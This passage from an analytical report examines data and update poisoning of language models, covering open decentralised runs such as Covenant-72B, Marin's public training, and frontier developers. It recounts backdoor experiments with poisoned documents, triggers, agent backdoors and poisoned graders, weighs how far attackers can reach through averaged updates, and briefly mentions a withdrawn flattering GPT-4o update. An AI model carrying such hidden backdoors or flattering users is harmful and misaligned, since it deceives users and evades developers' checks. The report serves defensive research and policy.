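Filters have done no better with fine-tuning data, which is small enough to examine closely. *Phantom Transfer* tested 11 defences, including a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and another that paraphrased every answer. None consistently stopped the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of these filters found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of only 37.8%.

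Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. A system can restrict the agent's access to the computer, or ask a person to confirm before the agent runs a program from the internet. These checks work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, but they don't help against a model that gives slanted answers.

### Contributors who send updates

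A contributor to a decentralised run can train on poisoned text and send the resulting update. Honest updates would again do little to counter the backdoor directly, apart from the gradual fading that Seddik and colleagues call absorption. In this respect, the finding about the number of poisoned documents probably carries over to decentralised runs.

The 250 documents remain in the training text however much clean text the developer adds, but an attacker's share of an averaged update shrinks as honest contributors join. One attacker with equal weight among 20 contributors supplies 5% of each round's update, or 0.5% if 180 honest contributors join. If a cap limits the size of updates, the attacker then needs about ten times as many rounds to push the model equally far. More honest contributors therefore help, even if none of them has seen the trigger.

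Whether they help enough depends on how much influence the attacker had to begin with. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens with an average of 16.9 updates per round, so a contributor who took part throughout would have processed about 65 billion tokens. The 420,000 tokens that planted the gibberish backdoor are less than 0.001% of that, and the 100 million tokens in the agent experiment are about 0.15%. A contributor could exceed both amounts by poisoning a tiny part of its work, though neither experiment involved a model this large.

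Spreading the poison over many rounds might not handicap an attacker either. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer training steps. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, limiting how much a contributor can change the model in one round would do little to stop an attacker who changes it slightly in every round.

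The figure of 250 documents can't serve as a safety limit when contributors send updates, however, because a contributor can calculate its update however it likes and may need less poisoned text, or none. But Covenant-72B's compression sent only the largest changes in each round, which could delay or weaken a faint backdoor. None of the pre-training experiments tested poisoned text under a per-contributor cap or this kind of compression.

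## How far the cases reach frontier training

Covenant-72B is much smaller than a frontier model, and most of the poisoning experiments used even smaller models. Attacks on shared updates would reach frontier models only if open training caught up with the leading companies, or if those companies began accepting updates from strangers. Attacks through text, labels, ratings and training tasks could already reach them, because the leading companies take such material from outsiders.

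### The gap in computing power

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and calculating the gradients takes about four more. Covenant-72B therefore needed

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

By the same formula, training Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which has similar benchmark scores, took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. So by 2026, models trained with open participation had roughly reached the level of a leading company's 2023 model.

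The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Companies usually keep these totals secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The largest Claude models may still have used more, as a LessWrong commenter points out under a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

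| Training run | Who supplied the computing power | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned total) | One organisation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | One company | Below 10²⁶ | Below 210 |
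| Grok 4 | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One company | Nearly 10²⁷ | About 2,100 |

The Claude figure makes the gap look smaller, but an open run with 10²⁶ operations would not necessarily produce a model as good as Claude. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and an open project would have to discover those methods or learn them from someone else.

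The poisoning experiments are even further from frontier scale than the open runs. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pre-training had 13 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, about 25,000 times fewer than Grok 4. Pre-training the four-billion-parameter command-line agent took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 200,000 times fewer than Grok 4. Nobody has publicly shown how these attacks behave at scales between these experiments and the frontier.

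### Whether the gap is closing

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs. Computation in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

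Slow connections are probably not the main obstacle, because newer methods exchange far less data than the simplest one, which would take about 5,000 years to synchronise a model of 671 billion parameters over home internet connections. The newer methods waste some computation, however. By a rough extrapolation, a run spread over 10,000 locations would need six times as much computation as a conventional one to produce an equally good model.

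The harder problem is finding enough hardware. Epoch AI considered two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues caution that its raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI training. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, a sum that would pay for a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs might grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years.

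That period looks too long, because at 20-fold a year a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. In that time the frontier would grow almost 100-fold at its own rate, leaving it about 20 times ahead of even the most optimistic projection for a decentralised run. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

Twentyfold growth from Covenant-72B would bring the largest open run to about 10²⁵ operations by early 2027. But the later open models from Pluralis and the Teutonic contest have only 8.6 billion parameters each, and a model of that size would need nearly 200 trillion training tokens to reach that total.

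Growth at the frontier may have slowed too, since GPT-6 Astra's total is only about twice Grok 4's. But the leading companies still have plenty of money for hardware. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. By comparison, the hardware for Covenant-72B would have cost nearly $2 million.

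### One owner, approved contributors or anyone

Some frontier runs use computers in several data centres. Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, as OpenAI did GPT-4.5. Companies divide the work because it is hard to get enough power at one site. The largest runs already need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030.

These companies may use some of the same communication-saving methods as Covenant AI, but this doesn't expose them to the same attackers. Each company chooses the hardware, software and staff at all its sites, so an attacker would have to break into a data centre's systems or recruit an insider to send a malicious update. Robust averaging could still help if one site were compromised. The company can also inspect the machines doing the training, which the organiser of an open run can't do.

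Some runs fall between these two arrangements, with many owners but only approved contributors. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, this way on one trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of machines at once. The start-up Nous Research also used an approved list for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on its Psyche network. Neither run produced a strong model. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

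An approved list makes fake identities much harder to use, and an expelled contributor can't simply return under a new name. But approval does little to reduce the weight of a malicious contributor who is on the list. With 14 equal contributors, each supplies about 7% of the averaged update, slightly more than in an average round of Covenant-72B. The list also doesn't protect against someone who breaks into an approved contributor's machines.

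Prime Intellect let anyone generate answers for INTELLECT-2, but according to Epoch AI it trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. This closed one route for an attacker, who could no longer submit poisoned answers. Meanwhile, the company opened another route by inviting outsiders to write training tasks for INTELLECT-3.

### Marin's open records and closed cluster

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024, shows that a developer can work in public without letting strangers do the training. One nonprofit employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). In August 2026, Marin started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the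 computing power.

Marin's training run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 processors each, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). These 792 processors belong to the cloud company CoreWeave. Clark's estimate for Covenant-72B is about 160. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and training logs during the run, and outsiders can comment on them. Pre-training on about 18 trillion tokens was due to finish on 1 December.

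The team also published a prediction of the model's final loss before training it. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the project's earlier work let it predict the loss of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. Crude sabotage would push the loss away from its expected path, so anyone watching the public charts could spot it. A backdoor might not be visible there, since the one Ersoy and colleagues planted through a pipeline hardly changed the loss.

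Using a trusted cluster also doesn't remove poisoned documents from the training text. Marin's staff assembled its training mixture from about 20 trillion tokens of source data, far more than they could read, so poisoned documents are as much a concern for Marin as for a closed company. But Marin's data recipe is available to outsiders, so if a researcher later identified a set of poisoned documents, outsiders could check whether the recipe included the documents' source.

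### What frontier developers take from outsiders

Web text is the largest outside contribution to frontier models, and a fixed number of pages may be enough to plant some simple backdoors. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists training data from the public internet, partner companies, users, human trainers and researchers.

Data vendors give a smaller group of people more direct influence, and some of their contractors have submitted careless or machine-written work. Users influence training through their ratings, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. Developers also buy reinforcement learning tasks. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) described start-ups that build environments for leading laboratories. A vendor that supplies both the tasks and their graders is in the position that let Guo and colleagues plant hidden backdoors.

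The main protection on all these routes is that the developer receives the material before training on it, so it can check the material or discard all of a supplier's work. A company that runs the training itself can also remove suspect material and retrain from an earlier copy of the model. An open run has fewer options, because an averaged update mixes good and bad contributions, which are hard to separate later.

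### What developers disclose about their checks

Developers disclose much more about where their data comes from than about how they check it for deliberate poisoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentions rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and reduce risks, and further filtering to reduce personal information. A filter for quality or privacy might remove some crude poison, but Graf and colleagues found that well-written false claims often survive even when a language model rewrites the text.

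A short passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 commits the company to using platforms that pay fairly and follow safe workplace practices. Well-paid workers may have less reason to cheat, but neither standard is a check on whether workers label data honestly.

To apply the preference experiments to a particular model, an outsider would need to know what share of the comparisons came from each supplier, how many people judged each pair and whether the same supplier also provided fine-tuning examples. Neither passage includes this information, so outsiders have to trust that the checks are good. The omission doesn't prove that the checks are weak. A company has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because attackers could use the details to avoid detection, and the reviewer instructions that Cox obtained show that at least some undisclosed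 checking takes place.

Summary figures would reveal less to attackers than a description of the methods. For example, a developer could publish the percentage of labels it had reviewed a second time, or the results of a test in which its own staff secretly submitted bad labels. The test results would be particularly informative because they would measure how often the checks catch someone trying to get past them.

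### What official guidance asks for

The US standards body NIST has published voluntary guidance on data and suppliers. Its 2024 supplement on secure development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it in training, fine-tuning or alignment, and track where the data came from when that is known. NIST's taxonomy of attacks suggests that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes so that people who download the data can tell whether the files have changed.

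Hashes work well against changes made to a page after a collector has listed it, but they can't protect against a page that was already poisoned, because its hash was computed from the poisoned version. The advice to look for signs of poisoning is sound but hard to follow, since filters have mostly done poorly in experiments. The recommendation to keep records of where data came from is probably more useful, because those records let a developer trace the damage once someone discovers it.

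Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to check training data for signs of tampering. They also agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased model parameters. Those background checks wouldn't normally cover an annotator on an outside platform, who has no access to the parameters but can still influence them through their annotations.

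That chapter applies to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, which the law presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount, and Marin's run would use about a quarter. The models most exposed to strangers' updates therefore fall outside the strictest part of the code unless regulators designate them for another reason. This is reasonable if the aim is to regulate the most capable models, but it can leave out less capable models that many people use.

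The threshold is in dispute. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations, but IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider a model's abilities, not just the size of a single training run. Neither change would put Covenant-72B over the threshold on computation alone.

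### The case for open training

Supporters of open training want to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Brukhman (2026) argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that people who see the race as a contest between the United States and China are missing a third competitor. Clark thinks the technology could move the frontier from single companies to "a larger federated collective", but only if it catches up.

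Decentralized training has so far spread power only modestly. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised $145 million, with the goal of training models comparable to OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is comparable to models from a much older generation. Its hardware requirements kept most individuals out, and contributors gained a share of the payments but little say over what the model should learn.

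Kryś and colleagues mention access to private data as another potential benefit. People and institutions hold large amounts of data that they won't give to an AI company, but they might let a shared model learn from it on their own machines. The resulting models could reflect local needs better. However, keeping the data private would also prevent the organiser from inspecting it for poison.

Supporters also value open models because anyone can inspect them. Independent researchers can run tests on Covenant-72B that a closed company would never permit, but its parameters don't show what data each contributor actually used. Marin offers a more complete record because one team carried out every step. Publishing the code, data recipe and logs makes a project easy to inspect, and a developer can do that without accepting updates from strangers.

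Public access also helps only if someone inspects the model, and access to Covenant-72B has not yet led to a published audit for backdoors. The argument for access is still persuasive as a criticism of closed frontier models, because outside users cannot examine their training data or parameters.

### Who can stop a run or recall a model

Critics worry that open training removes the party who could vet contributors, halt a dangerous run or recall a bad model. Kryś and colleagues describe a network whose computers coordinate directly, accept newcomers without approval and reorganise when a machine fails. Such a network might offer "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Kryś and colleagues note that developers of decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off-switch but have not found a clear solution.

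No existing project fully fits that description. Covenant AI ran the software that coordinated its training, so it could probably have halted the run. Pluralis and Prime Intellect also kept essential steps of their open runs on trusted machines. The critics' concern about halting therefore applies mostly to a future design, but their concern about vetting applies now, because a project open to anyone can judge contributors only by the work they submit.

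Whether a model can be recalled depends on who has its parameters, not on who trained it. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's servers. Nobody can withdraw every copy of Covenant-72B, but the same is true of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained alone and then released. The developer of an open model can publish a warning and a corrected version but can't make anyone install the correction.

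Kryś and colleagues point out that authorities could still intervene at the data centres where people run large open models at scale. This argument is more convincing for very large models than for Covenant-72B, whose parameters take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each and so fit in the memory of a single server with several modern processors.

### Final safety training and responsibility

In each of the main examples, one organisation kept control of the last stage of training. Covenant AI did the final chat training offline, and Open Athena has built its own system for Marin's later training. This gives a responsible developer a chance to correct visible misbehaviour and test the model before release. It is weaker protection against a hidden backdoor, which may survive safety training. It also doesn't protect people who download a base model and adapt it themselves, and Covenant AI released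 its base model alongside the chat version.

Teutonic has no documented safety training, so a business that builds a product on its model would have to do that training itself, without knowing what earlier winners had put into the parameters.

Responsibility for a poisoned release is easiest to assign when one company trains the model and sells access to it. Customers and regulators know whom to approach, and the company can change the model for everyone. With Covenant-72B, a user would naturally turn to Covenant AI, but the model's Apache licence, like most open-source licences, offers no warranty. The contributor who poisoned the model might be known only by an account name.

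Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, when a consortium develops a model, its coordinator is usually the provider with legal duties. Covenant AI would probably fit that role if it offered its model in the EU. The guidelines would be much harder to apply to a network of equals with no coordinator, or to a contest like Teutonic, where 203 successive winners supplied the parameters.
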